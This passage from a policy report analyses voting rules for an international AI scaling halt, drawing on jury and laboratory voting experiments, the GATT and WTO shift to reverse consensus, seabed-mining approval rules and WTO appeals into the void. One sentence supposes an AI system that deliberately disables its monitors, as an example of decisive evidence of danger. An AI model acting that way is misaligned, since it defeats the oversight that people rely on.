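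For an AI halt, it would help if states had to publish their test results in a form that others could check. A government would then find it harder to misreport its evidence, although it could still withhold some.

### Laboratory experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six. They varied whether conviction required a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The group results fit the theory less well, because without deliberation, mistaken convictions under unanimity fell from 19% in groups of three to 3% in groups of six, although the theory predicted a rise.

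A larger experiment compared unanimity with a rule that lets voters object without blocking. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, ran 48 sessions of 18 students each at the University of Bonn. In every round, a computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar with equal probability, and each student saw one ball drawn from it. Groups of nine then voted on the jar's colour without talking. Red was the default. In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. Students played 50 rounds and were paid for five. For each of those five, every group member earned €2.50 if the group decided correctly and €0.25 if it did not.

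Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted blue. Under majority with a veto, each student could vote blue, vote red or veto, and the group chose blue if a majority voted blue and nobody vetoed. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) had argued on theoretical grounds in *Get rid of unanimity rule*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, that majority with a veto is better than the unanimous rules in common use, because a voter can report doubts without deciding the outcome alone.

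In the second version, a red ball was much stronger evidence. The blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar was 30% red, so a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar. That was enough to outweigh eight blue balls seen by the other students. The table gives the share of mistaken group decisions in the last 25 rounds.

| Rule | One red ball is weak evidence | One red ball outweighs eight blue |
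|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

When a red ball was weak evidence, unanimity produced three times as many mistakes as majority with a veto. Almost all of the extra mistakes were cases of wrongly keeping the default, the equivalent of a mistaken halt. Since each jar was equally likely, groups under the unanimity rule must have made this mistake in roughly three quarters of the rounds when the jar was blue.

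Some students reasoned strategically and others did not. Of those who saw a red ball under unanimity, 31% always blocked and 41% always voted blue. Strategic theory predicts that students with a red ball would block 23% of the time, but they blocked 47% of the time. So under unanimity the groups made fewer errors equivalent to a mistaken release than the theory predicts, and more equivalent to a mistaken halt.

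When one red ball outweighed everything else, simple majority did much worse than unanimity and majority with a veto, which did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. If a single state might discover decisive evidence of danger, such as a system that deliberately disables its monitors, the members would have a good reason to let one state block a release. Majority with a veto would give them that protection and let states with milder doubts vote no without blocking the release. However, it would not stop a state from using its veto to demand payment.

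The labels on the options affected how students voted. Bouton and colleagues also tested "constructive abstention", under which the buttons were blue, abstain and red, and a single red vote blocked. This is logically identical to majority with a veto, but mistakes in the main version rose from 12.7% to 36.3%. Students who saw a red ball usually abstained, but they voted red, and so blocked, 28% of the time, compared with 2% under majority with a veto. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the same economists had recommended constructive abstention as a practical reform and reported strong experimental support for it. In the 2016 results, however, it did not do significantly better than ordinary unanimity in either version.

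### From students to states

Bouton and colleagues doubt that relabelling would affect experienced voters such as members of the UN Security Council, but they did not test any. Diplomats would presumably understand a veto better than students do in the first few rounds. They would also have instructions from home and careers to protect. An official might prefer a long mistaken halt, which nobody would blame on him personally, to a small chance of approving a disaster.

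The bigger difference is that the experiment gave everyone the same goal and told them exactly how reliable their evidence was, while states would have neither a shared goal nor that information. Nine students who all earn €2.50 for the right answer have no reason to mislead each other, but a state that is behind in AI may want a halt to continue even if it knows scaling is safe. The experiments therefore can't predict error rates for a treaty body. They show that unanimity can keep a group in a bad default even when nobody has a selfish reason to block, which suggests that selfish reasons would make the problem worse.

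Discussion might narrow the gap between the rules. According to Bouton and colleagues, Goeree and Yariv found in 2011 that the voting rule had much less effect when subjects could communicate, even in cases where, in theory, communication should not reduce it.

### Who would pay for the evidence?

The models above take the evidence as given. Under a halt, states would have to produce it, and some of the most useful evidence might come from the activity they had banned. They could allow a limited trial, such as one large, closely supervised training run, but they would have to vote on that too.

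Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that may be good for some members and bad for others. Members can learn whether the risky option is good for them only while the group is using it. He finds that the group experiments too little, because each voter expects to lose control of later decisions once the others have learned what suits them.

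For example, suppose three states consider a trial that would lower each one's payoff by 1. Afterwards, each will know whether lasting scaling would be worth 4 or −8 to it. The two values are equally likely and independent across states. A state that could decide alone would run the trial, because it would continue scaling only if the value turned out to be 4, which gives an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1.

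If a majority decides what happens after the trial, a state that does well from scaling gets its 4 only if at least one of the others does well too, which happens three quarters of the time. A state that does badly loses 8 if it is outvoted, which happens one quarter of the time. The trial is now worth 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 to each state, so all three vote against it.

If all three states must agree to continue after the trial, no state can be forced to continue, but the chance that scaling suits all three is only one in eight. The trial is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the states reject it again. With ten states, the expected gain before costs falls from 0.5 to 0.004. A state that learns scaling suits it then gains almost nothing from the news, because at least one other state will probably block scaling.

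One remedy is to commit to a trial of fixed length, with no votes until it is over. Freer, Martinelli and Wang tested a similar idea in the laboratory in *Collective experimentation* (2020). In theory, a rule with no votes during the experiment was best, but groups using simple majority did better, perhaps because being able to stop early helped them correct their mistakes. An AI trial could also cause irreversible harm, which is a further reason to allow an early stop. The voters in Strulovici's model can always return to the safe option, so what he counts as too little experimentation might be sensible caution for AI.

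States could also pay for research that stays below the compute threshold, and the voting rule would affect how much they were willing to spend. Suppose resuming is worth 100 to the leading state, scaling has an even chance of being safe, and the other states can't judge its safety without a large research programme. After the programme, ten states vote with the probabilities used earlier. Counting only correct releases, the leader would pay up to 49 for the research under the seven-vote rule and up to 17 under unanimity. If 50 states had to be unanimous, it would pay up to about 0.26.

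A state that wants the halt to continue for its own reasons would pay nothing for research, since the halt stays in place as long as evidence is lacking. It might even prefer that nobody did the research. The leading states and their companies would then bear most of the cost, and the other members would have good reason to distrust their findings. If the halt lapsed unless members renewed it, states that wanted to keep it would have to show that scaling was still dangerous, which would give them more reason to pay for the research.

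## From the GATT veto to automatic adoption: texts and negotiating records

Trade negotiators replaced positive consensus with reverse consensus in stages between 1989 and 1994. Their records show what governments wanted in return for giving up a veto and which vetoes they kept.

### How the veto arose

GATT began operating in 1948 with two short articles on disputes. Article XXII obliged governments to consult each other. Article XXIII allowed a government that believed it was losing the benefits of the agreement to take the matter to the members as a whole, who had to investigate and then make recommendations or give a ruling. In serious cases, the members could also let the complainant retaliate by suspending trade concessions. Neither article mentions panels or sets a voting rule.

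The members worked out a procedure as cases arrived. Zimmermann (2006), in *Negotiating the Review of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, recounts that in 1948 the chairman ruled on a Dutch complaint about Cuban consular taxes, and Cuba later reported removing the discriminatory tax. From 1949 the members sent complaints to working parties that included both disputants, and from 1952 to panels of neutral experts. A panel heard both sides, then drafted its report without them, but the report had no legal force until the members adopted it.

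GATT's general voting rule was a simple majority of the votes cast. According to *The Differences between the Panel Procedures of the GATT and the WTO* (Kantchevski, 2007), this rule originally covered panel reports too. During the 1950s, members made a habit of deciding by consensus instead, and in 1982 their ministers reaffirmed consensus as the traditional method. The loser's veto therefore came from custom rather than from the treaty.

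A government facing a complaint could use its veto at every stage: the creation of a panel, the adoption of its report, and the winner's request for permission to retaliate. In 1982 the members considered but did not agree on a "consensus minus two" rule, which would have excluded both disputants from the decision to adopt a report. Kantchevski doubts that it would have helped, because a loser could easily have found one other government to object on its behalf.

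The veto probably also affected what panels wrote. Kantchevski points out that panelists knew their report could be adopted only if the loser accepted it. Hudec (1999) describes in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* how panels in the early decades used vague language that left plenty of room for negotiation.

### Complaints, rulings and blocked reports

*A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) counts 207 complaints between 1948 and 1989. The WTO's *GATT Disputes* lists 316 between 1948 and 1995. In the table, a ruling "failed" if the defendant took no action, or if it lifted an illegal restriction only after the complainant had given in to the defendant's demands.

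| Period of complaint | Complaints | Rulings | Rulings that found a violation | Violation rulings that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| 1960–69 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1970–79 | 32 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 1980–89 | 115 | 47 | 40 | 7 |
| Total | 207 | 88 | 68 | 7 |

Despite the veto, every violation ruling before the 1980s led to at least a partial correction, apart from one whose result is unknown. In the 1980s, 33 of 40 such rulings did. Hudec and colleagues suggest that the rate fell partly because the system had succeeded, and governments that trusted it brought harder cases against measures with strong political support at home.

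Blocked reports are harder to count. The members never acted on the panel's report in 17 of the 88 cases with rulings, but usually because the parties had already settled. The loser blocked the report in two of the seven failures. Canada kept a duty on European beef after a panel found it illegal, and the United States objected to a report that recommended refunding duties on Swedish steel pipes. Reverse consensus would have made no difference in three others, where the members adopted the report but the loser postponed compliance pending the outcome of wider trade negotiations.

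In the 1980s, governments dropped 23 complaints before obtaining a ruling, either because they reached an impasse or because they yielded to the other side, compared with four in the previous three decades. The prospect of a veto may explain some of these, but others had a different cause. For example, the United States dropped its restrictions on European steel pipes only when the European Community agreed to limit its exports.

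Blocking became common only in GATT's last years. Of the last 29 panel rulings, issued between 1990 and 1995, Hudec found that the members failed to adopt 12, including six of the last nine. He attributes this to the approach of the WTO. A government that blocks a ruling normally weakens a system it will want to use itself, but these governments expected a new system without a veto within a few years, so they had little to lose by blocking. Maggi and Morelli's model would predict this, since in it states accept unwelcome decisions only to preserve future cooperation.

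### A ruling that waited four years

In 1973 the European Community complained about American tax breaks for exporters that sold through special companies called Domestic International Sales Corporations (DISCs). That year the United States complained about tax practices in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. The panels found violations in all four cases.

The United States and the European defendants blocked the rulings against them for four years. In December 1981 the members adopted all four reports, subject to an agreed understanding. Hudec and colleagues read this outcome as reversing the three rulings against the European governments while leaving the American violation in place. The United States then replaced the DISC law with one that left much of the problem uncorrected, and in 1997 the European Community challenged the replacement too.

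The veto therefore gave the European governments more than a delay. They lost before the panel, refused to accept the result, and ended up with a decision in their favour. This wasn't obviously a bad outcome, because Hudec lists the DISC ruling among several that critics attacked as poorly reasoned. When a panel makes a legal mistake, a veto may be the only way to stop the mistake from becoming law.

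### From the 1988 remark to the 1994 text

The European Community made a similar argument during the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. *Arrested norm development* recounts that, in a paper dated 2 March 1988, the Community admitted that the veto might seem "illogical" but called it "equally illogical" to take the veto away. A panel report settles one dispute, but it also interprets rules that bind the loser in future. Without a veto, a government could acquire obligations it had never agreed to.

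Governments were already divided at the first meeting of the negotiating group on disputes, in April 1987. The European Community and Japan wanted a system based mainly on conciliation. The United States, supported by Canada and some others, wanted legally binding interpretations. A third group thought the two approaches could be combined.

The negotiators had a limited reform ready by December 1988, and the members adopted it on 12 April 1989. It gave a government 10 days to answer a request for consultations and 30 days to begin them. If the talks failed, the complainant could ask for a panel after 60 days. The GATT Council, where the members took most decisions, then had to set one up by the second meeting at which the request was on the agenda, unless it decided otherwise. Since the Council decided by consensus, a defendant could now delay a panel by one meeting but not prevent it.

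At this point, reverse consensus applied only to establishing panels. Adopting a panel's report still required positive consensus, so a government could still block the findings against it. According to Hudec, the general view at the time was that disputes went better when defendants took part voluntarily. Governments saw little use in forcing rulings on a country that was not prepared to accept them.

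Hudec writes that governments changed their minds in less than a year because of an American law. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 provided for sanctions against countries that the United States itself judged to have broken trade rules or treated its exports unreasonably. Congress greatly expanded it in 1988, and the other GATT members found this so threatening that they called a special session of the Council to demand a change of policy. The United States replied that GATT was too slow and weak to protect its interests, and emphasized the veto in particular. The others then offered to remove the veto if the United States stopped imposing sanctions on its own authority.

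Zimmermann dates the final agreement on disputes to 19 December 1991. The next day the GATT secretariat issued a draft of the whole Uruguay Round package, often called the Dunkel text after GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel. The draft became the basis for the agreements governments signed in April 1994, including the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which took effect with the WTO on 1 January 1995.

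The bargaining models earlier in the report help explain the reversal. Governments had rejected automatic adoption when the alternative was the old GATT system, but it looked much better to them once the alternative was a series of American sanctions. A government's willingness to give up a veto over an AI halt would likewise depend on what it expected to happen without an agreement.

### What governments got for the veto

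Complainants, including the United States, gained a procedure that defendants could not block. In exchange, Article 23 of the Understanding bars members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules, and from retaliating without authorisation.

The United States kept Section 301, the procedure under which American companies can ask their government to act against foreign trade barriers. Hudec writes that the United States would not guarantee that it would never impose unilateral sanctions, and suggested that its promise amounted to conceding that such sanctions would be illegal. To secure American agreement, negotiators also dropped a requirement to bring domestic legislation into line with the new dispute rules, according to Zimmermann.

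Governments that feared bad rulings could now appeal to the Appellate Body, whereas GATT had offered no appeal. Panels also had to show both parties an interim report and consider their comments before finishing. These safeguards partly met the European Community's 1988 objection, but they left the final decision with adjudicators instead of the losing government.

The members also kept the exclusive authority to adopt binding interpretations of WTO agreements, which they exercise in the General Council or the Ministerial Conference rather than in the body that adopts rulings. This was meant to separate the two functions that the European Community had distinguished, so that a government could lose a case without losing its say over the law. However, the separation also meant that a panel's interpretation, which one government could block under GATT, now stands unless enough members agree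 to replace it. *Arrested norm development* reports that the members have never adopted an interpretation of their own.

### Where historians differ

Accounts differ on how much harm the veto did. *Arrested norm development* reports that GATT governments used it regularly and that the system became increasingly dysfunctional in the 1980s. Kantchevski cites the trade lawyer Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, who saw more and more reports being blocked in that decade, but also David Palmeter and Petros Mavroidis, who considered blocking very rare. Hudec thinks the veto had little effect on overall success before 1990, because governments usually felt pressure to comply whether or not the members had adopted a ruling.

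Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A losing government can remove the disputed tariff while the report remains blocked, or let the members adopt a report it has no intention of following. Hudec and colleagues counted whether the complainant got what it was owed. On that measure, the veto looks less damaging than it does to a lawyer concerned with whether rulings become binding.

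Hudec and Zimmermann also differ on the dates. Hudec says governments agreed on the basic elements within a year of the December 1988 decision, and on the whole new system by the end of 1990. Zimmermann says the United States and the European Community were still arguing about automatic adoption in 1989 and 1990, and settled it only in December 1991. If Zimmermann is right, governments that blocked reports in 1990 and most of 1991 could not yet be sure that the veto would disappear, and Hudec's explanation fits the later cases better than the earlier ones.

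Scholars also disagree about how much reverse consensus achieved. Palmeter and Mavroidis (2012), in *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, credit it with making WTO dispute settlement probably the most effective adjudication in public international law. Hudec gives more weight to political will. He points out that the governments that signed the new rules were much the same ones that had sometimes ignored the old ones, and he expected them to ignore some WTO rulings too.

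### Four decisions that only a consensus can stop

Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, all members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB). It takes four decisions by reverse consensus.

| Decision | Article | Default | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | 6.1 | The DSB sets up the panel | The meeting after the one at which the request first appears on the agenda |
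| Panel report | 16.4 | The DSB adopts the report, unless a party appeals | 60 days from circulation |
| Appellate Body report | 17.14 | The DSB adopts the report and the parties must accept it | 30 days from circulation |
| Retaliation | 22.6 | The DSB authorises it | 30 days from the end of the loser's time to comply |

A complainant normally has to try consultations for 60 days before it can request a panel. It can have a special DSB meeting called within 15 days rather than wait for the next regular one.

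Once the panel's report is out, members have at least 20 days to read it. Members that object must circulate their reasons at least ten days before the DSB meets to consider the report. The DSB records these objections, but they do not block adoption. An appeal postpones the decision. The Appellate Body should finish within 60 days and may not take more than 90.

Adoption makes the ruling binding, but the loser still has to change its policy. If it can't do so immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time", which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it misses that deadline, the complainant can ask for negotiations on compensation. After 20 days without a deal, the complainant can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

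The DSB then authorises retaliation unless there is a consensus to refuse. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the violation causes. If the loser disputes the amount, an arbitrator sets it, and the DSB authorises that figure, again by reverse consensus. A loser that would rather accept the retaliation can keep the illegal measure in place.

The time limits can conflict. If the parties disagree about whether the loser has complied, they can return to a panel, which has 90 days to report. By then the 30 days for automatic authorisation may have passed, and the Understanding leaves open whether reverse consensus still applies to a late request. Zimmermann lists the order of these steps among the subjects of later reform talks. A similar rule for AI would need to specify what happens if a required technical report arrives after the default takes effect.

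### What stayed under positive consensus

Article 2.4 of the Understanding makes ordinary consensus the general rule for DSB decisions. Reverse consensus is an exception that applies only where an article provides for it. Positive consensus therefore still governs:

- appointing and reappointing the seven members of the Appellate Body (Article 17.2)
- adding names to the list of possible panelists (Article 8.4)
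- approving the loser's own proposal for how long it needs to comply (Article 21.3)
- adopting reports on complaints about a general "situation", as opposed to a breach or a particular measure (Article 26.2)
- amending the Understanding itself, under the agreement that established the WTO.

For some of these decisions, the drafters made sure that an objection would not stop the case. If the DSB doesn't approve the loser's timetable, the parties negotiate one, and if that fails, an arbitrator sets it. If the parties can't agree within 20 days on who should sit on a panel, either of them can ask the WTO's director-general to choose.

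The Appellate Body has no such fallback. Article 17.2 requires the DSB to fill vacancies as they arise, but provides no way to do so if a member objects. Although a government cannot block a report, it can therefore block the appointment of the people who would write it, as the United States later did. Similarly, if states had to agree unanimously on who runs the technical agency overseeing AI scaling, a state that opposed halts could leave the agency without leadership and so prevent it from recommending one.

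### Automatic approval of seabed mining

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea used reverse consensus in 1982, before the WTO existed. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to manage mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. Before mining, a state or a company sponsored by a state has to submit a plan of work. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines the plan and advises the Council, which has 36 member states.

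Under Article 162(2)(j), a plan that the Commission recommended counted as approved unless a Council member objected in writing within 14 days, alleging that the plan did not meet the convention's requirements. An objection led to conciliation. If the objector maintained the objection after conciliation, the plan still counted as approved unless the Council rejected it by consensus, excluding the applicant state or the company's sponsor. A sponsor therefore needed only one of the 35 other Council members to oppose the rejection.

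If the Commission advised against a plan or gave no advice, however, approval took three quarters of the members present and voting, or 27 votes if all 36 took part. Favorable advice could therefore reduce the number of supporters a mining project needed from 27 to one. This would have given the Commission's experts great influence, and governments a strong reason to care who they were.

The Council never used this rule. Several industrial states had refused to join the convention because of its mining provisions, so in July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that rewrote those provisions before the convention entered into force that November. Section 3 of the agreement's annex replaces Article 162(2)(j) with a rule that the Council must approve a recommended plan unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally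 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

This is a reverse qualified majority, but the two thirds must include a majority in each of the Council's four "chambers". Three chambers have four members each and represent, respectively, major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats form the fourth chamber.

If all 36 members vote, a rejection takes 24 votes, so any 13 members can save a plan. Two members of a four-member chamber can also save it, because a two-two vote is not a majority. In theory, two investor states could secure approval against the other 34 members. The sponsor could be one of the two, because the 1994 rule no longer excludes it. Rejecting a plan is easier than under the 1982 text, but the states most interested in mining can still block a rejection.

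Both versions of the seabed rule favour mining. If the Council cannot agree, a recommended mining project goes ahead, whereas under the proposed AI rule disagreement would keep the ban on scaling in place. The seabed rule protects states that want to mine from others that might refuse permission for political reasons. States that accepted it did not agree to let a single other government keep their industry closed indefinitely. If drafters copied the 1982 rule for AI, a developer could start a large training run once the agency had recommended it, and any one state other than the developer's sponsor could prevent the rest from stopping it.

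## The WTO record since 1995: rulings, settlements and ways around the rule

WTO members have never reached a consensus to reject a panel or Appellate Body report. Losing governments have instead delayed rulings, disputed their validity, or kept them from coming up for adoption. The most effective method today is to appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members left to hear the case.

### Complaints and rulings

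The WTO numbers complaints in the order they arrive. Number 646 is a Brazilian complaint about American tariffs, which members discussed in November 2026 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Governments filed about half that number of complaints in 48 years under the GATT. Jorge Castro, head of the WTO's legal affairs division, told the Mail & Guardian that the United States has brought 124 of the WTO complaints and the European Union 114 (*Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026).

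By the WTO's count, its adjudicators have issued more than 350 rulings. Members have adopted most of them. The main exceptions are recent panel reports that a party has appealed.

A consensus against a report would have to include the winner, but a winner that no longer wants a ruling can more easily leave the report off the agenda, because even automatic adoption depends in practice on someone asking for it. The European Communities did something similar in 1999, after asking a panel to presume that its revised banana import rules were legal. The panel declined, nobody asked the members to adopt its report, and the report remains unadopted.

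WTO members have filed 55 complaints since the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about 8 a year, down from about 24 a year before the change. The total rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The loss of appeals probably explains some of the decline, because members have less reason to file a complaint when the loser can stop the ruling from taking effect. But governments have also settled more trade conflicts outside the WTO since then, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the decline the loss of appeals caused.

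### Settling before the ruling

Most complaints end without a ruling. A rule about adopting reports therefore has much of its effect on the settlements that governments reach beforehand.

Suppose removing a tariff is worth 100 to a complainant that has an 80% chance of winning and would spend 10 on the case. Suppose also that losers comply with every adopted ruling. If losers can block the adoption of half the rulings against them, litigation is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the complainant. If adoption is automatic, litigation is worth 70. The complainant should then turn down any settlement worth less than 70, so automatic adoption should lead to better offers even in cases that never reach a panel.

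Rulings can influence settlements even if nobody enforces them. In *Adjudication without Enforcement in GATT Disputes*, Eric Reinhardt (2001) modelled a defendant that can ignore a ruling but does not know how determined the complainant is. The defendant may fear that losing would embolden the complainant, and so offer concessions early. Reinhardt tested this on GATT disputes from 1948 to 1994 and found that defendants made concessions mainly before a ruling, and much less through compliance afterwards. Marc Busch and Reinhardt (2000) reached a similar conclusion in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, which compared early settlement under GATT and the WTO.

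In *Developing Countries and GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, Busch and Reinhardt (2003) then asked which complainants had gained from the new system. They classified disputes by whether the defendant gave the complainant all, some or none of what it asked for. The table shows how often complainants got everything they asked for.

| Complainant | Full concessions under GATT | Full concessions under the WTO |
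|---|---|---|
| Developed country | 40% | 74% |
| Developing country | 36% | 50% |

Both groups did better under the WTO, but the gap between them grew from 4 to 24 percentage points, even though ending the veto took away a tool that powerful defendants could use against weak complainants. Busch and Reinhardt attributed the gap to legal capacity. Defendants are most willing to settle during consultations, but a government without experienced trade lawyers is less able to present a strong case at that stage, and may get a serious offer only after an expensive panel case, or never. Small economies also have less power to retaliate if the defendant ignores the ruling.

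These results cover only the WTO's first few years, and the voting rule was one of several changes. The WTO also introduced appeals, fixed deadlines, and new agreements on services and intellectual property.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments choose which complaints to file, and a new voting rule changes that choice. Suppose that under GATT they brought 100 easy cases and obtained concessions in 80. Under the WTO, they obtain concessions in 90 of 100 such cases and are confident enough to bring 100 hard cases too, of which 40 succeed. The overall success rate falls from 80% to 65%, even though more easy cases succeed and governments win 40 hard cases they would not have brought under GATT.

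Governments that expect automatic adoption may also stop breaking the clearest rules, or settle as soon as anyone complains. Panels will then hear the cases where the law is unclear or the defendant is stubborn, so compliance with rulings could fall because the system is working well. Dispute counts also leave out the tariffs that governments decided not to impose.

Comparing rich and poor complainants helps somewhat, because the rules changed for both at the same time. But the mix of cases may have changed differently for each group, for example if automatic adoption encouraged poorer countries with little experience to file their first complaints. Larger data sets do not solve this problem by themselves. *The WTO Dispute Settlement System 1995-2015* (Johannesson and Mavroidis, 2016) presents a data set on the first twenty years, but its descriptive statistics cannot separate the effect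 of the voting rule from changes in the cases.

The compliance record also depends on how researchers measure it. By official estimates, members comply with about 90% of rulings. Stephen Chaudoin, Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc (2016), in *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?*, found no consistent increase in defendants' imports of the disputed products afterwards. Both findings can be true, since a government can repeal an illegal tariff and protect the same industry in another way. Lauren Peritz (2020) found in *When Are International Institutions Effective?* that governments are less likely to comply when more actors at home, such as a second chamber of parliament, can block the necessary changes. Automatic adoption prevents the losing government from vetoing a ruling at the WTO, but domestic actors can still block the changes needed to comply.

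None of this evidence shows how much reverse consensus achieved by itself. It is consistent with the bargaining models, in which a side gains concessions when the default changes in its favour, provided it can use its position.

### Objecting to the agenda

In 1997 the European Communities lost a case about import rules that favoured bananas from former European colonies. They had until 1 January 1999 to comply, and introduced new rules that the United States considered just as illegal. The United States asked the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) for permission to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year, and the DSB met on 25 January to consider the request.

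Authorisation was automatic unless there was a consensus against it, but only for 30 days after the compliance deadline. However, the DSB approves its agenda by ordinary consensus at the start of each meeting. Several banana-exporting countries, including Saint Lucia and Dominica, objected to including the American request, and the chair suspended the meeting. If they had kept objecting for another week, the United States might have lost its right to automatic authorisation.

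Members found a compromise within days. The European Communities asked for arbitration on the amount, and in April 1999 the arbitrators set it at $191.4 million a year, which the DSB authorised. The objection caused only a delay, but it showed that a few states that could not block a decision could still try to stop the meeting from getting to it. An AI treaty could avoid this by placing the agency's recommendations on the agenda automatically.

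### Disputing that a report is a report

In early 2020 the Appellate Body issued a report on American duties on Canadian glossy paper. When the DSB met in March to adopt it, the United States argued that the document was not a valid Appellate Body report. It said none of the three people responsible was properly a member, because their terms had expired or, in one case, because of ties to the Chinese government. Appellate Body members must be independent of all governments.

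The United States argued that reverse consensus applied only to genuine Appellate Body reports, so the DSB could adopt this document only by positive consensus. The United States refused to join such a consensus, but the other members did not accept its argument, and the DSB adopted the report.

If the argument had succeeded, a losing party could have regained its old veto by finding a procedural fault in the ruling. The argument had some basis, because a default that takes effect automatically needs some test of what counts as a recommendation. An AI agency might recommend a halt after a deadline has passed, or with too few experts present. If the treaty does not say who decides whether the recommendation is valid, each state could claim that the default did or did not take effect, depending on whether it liked the recommendation.

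### Blocking appointments

WTO members adopt reports automatically, but they choose the Appellate Body's members by positive consensus. The body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each case. The United States opposed the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016, and from 2017 it blocked the selection of replacements. As terms ended, the body shrank to one member in December 2019 and none a year later, according to *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry, METI. President Biden's administration kept the block in place. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the administration wanted to reconsider appeals as part of wider reform.

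A large group of members regularly proposes to start filling the seats. The United States refused for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026, according to McLoone (2026). It refused for the 102nd time on 24 November, and by then 132 of the organisation's 166 members sponsored the proposal, according to the WTO. That would be enough votes even under a rule that required three quarters of all members.

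Members cannot outvote the United States, however. The agreement that created the WTO allows votes on many matters when consensus fails, but a footnote excludes DSB decisions. Some lawyers have proposed ways around this, such as moving the decision to another body, but members have not tried any of them.

The United States gives up very little by objecting at each meeting. It can no longer appeal properly when it loses a case, but it gains protection from rulings it dislikes, and the other members have not found a way to impose a serious penalty for refusing.

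The sponsors say members have no choice, because the Dispute Settlement Understanding says they "shall" fill vacancies as they arise. On this view, the United States breaks an obligation each time it objects. But there is no fallback for appointments, so the obligation has no effect if one member ignores it.

### Appealing to an empty body

Without an Appellate Body, a losing government can stop adoption in four steps.

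1. The panel circulates its report, and the winner asks the DSB to adopt it.
2. Before the DSB meets, the loser notifies the members that it is appealing. The DSB then may not consider the report until the appeal is over.
3. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear the appeal. It has none, so the appeal never ends.
4. Since the DSB never adopts the report, the loser faces no deadline for complying, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

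Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". At no point do the members vote, so reverse consensus never comes into play.

Indonesia won a panel ruling against European duties on its stainless steel and asked the Dispute Settlement Body to adopt it in November 2025. The European Union appealed, and the item came off the agenda (Kanth, 2025, *US again blocks Appellate appointments, DSS reform talks to restart?*). On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. Around the same time, it appealed a ruling against some of its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

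Complainants can also block a ruling by appealing it. In 2021 a panel rejected China's case against American tariffs on solar cells, and China appealed. China had no tariff of its own to defend, but its appeal kept WTO members from adopting legal reasoning it disliked.

In September 2026 Castro put the number of appeals into the void at 25, including four in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian. This count probably excludes appeals that were already pending when the Appellate Body stopped working.

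In the two years to March 2026, members adopted the panel reports in five disputes without an appeal and settled another eight disputes among themselves, according to a WTO statement in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, told reporters that the "most frustrating myth" was that the system did not function, though she agreed that people should worry about appeals into the void, The Jakarta Post reported. Simon Lester, a trade lawyer, is more pessimistic in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, where he writes that governments have appealed most panel reports into the void, which makes WTO rules extremely difficult to enforce.

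The number of settlements does not show which of these two views is right. In the earlier example, litigation was worth 70 to a complainant when adoption was automatic. If the defendant is certain to appeal into the void, litigation is worth −10, because the complainant pays for a case and gets nothing. The complainant should then accept almost any offer. A settlement may therefore mean that the system works or that the complainant had no better option, and we would need to know the terms to tell which.

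Appeals were already common before the Appellate Body stopped working. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, cites a count in which losing or dissatisfied parties appealed about 90% of 105 recent panel reports. The drafters had added appeals partly to reassure governments that feared bad rulings. Leaving the Appellate Body without members turned this safeguard into a veto, with no change to the text.

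### Agreeing to wait

Some parties agree to postpone the adoption of a ruling. In April 2023, a panel ruled for Chinese Taipei in a dispute about India's tariffs on technology products. By mid-2026 the two sides had obtained nine postponements, the latest until 27 October 2026, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that reports on trade talks. China and Türkiye have delayed the adoption of a ruling on electric vehicles until 17 December 2026, according to the WTO.

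The winner may accept a delay because the loser can appeal and end the process if the winner insists on adoption. While the report awaits adoption, the two sides can negotiate, and each still has something to offer.

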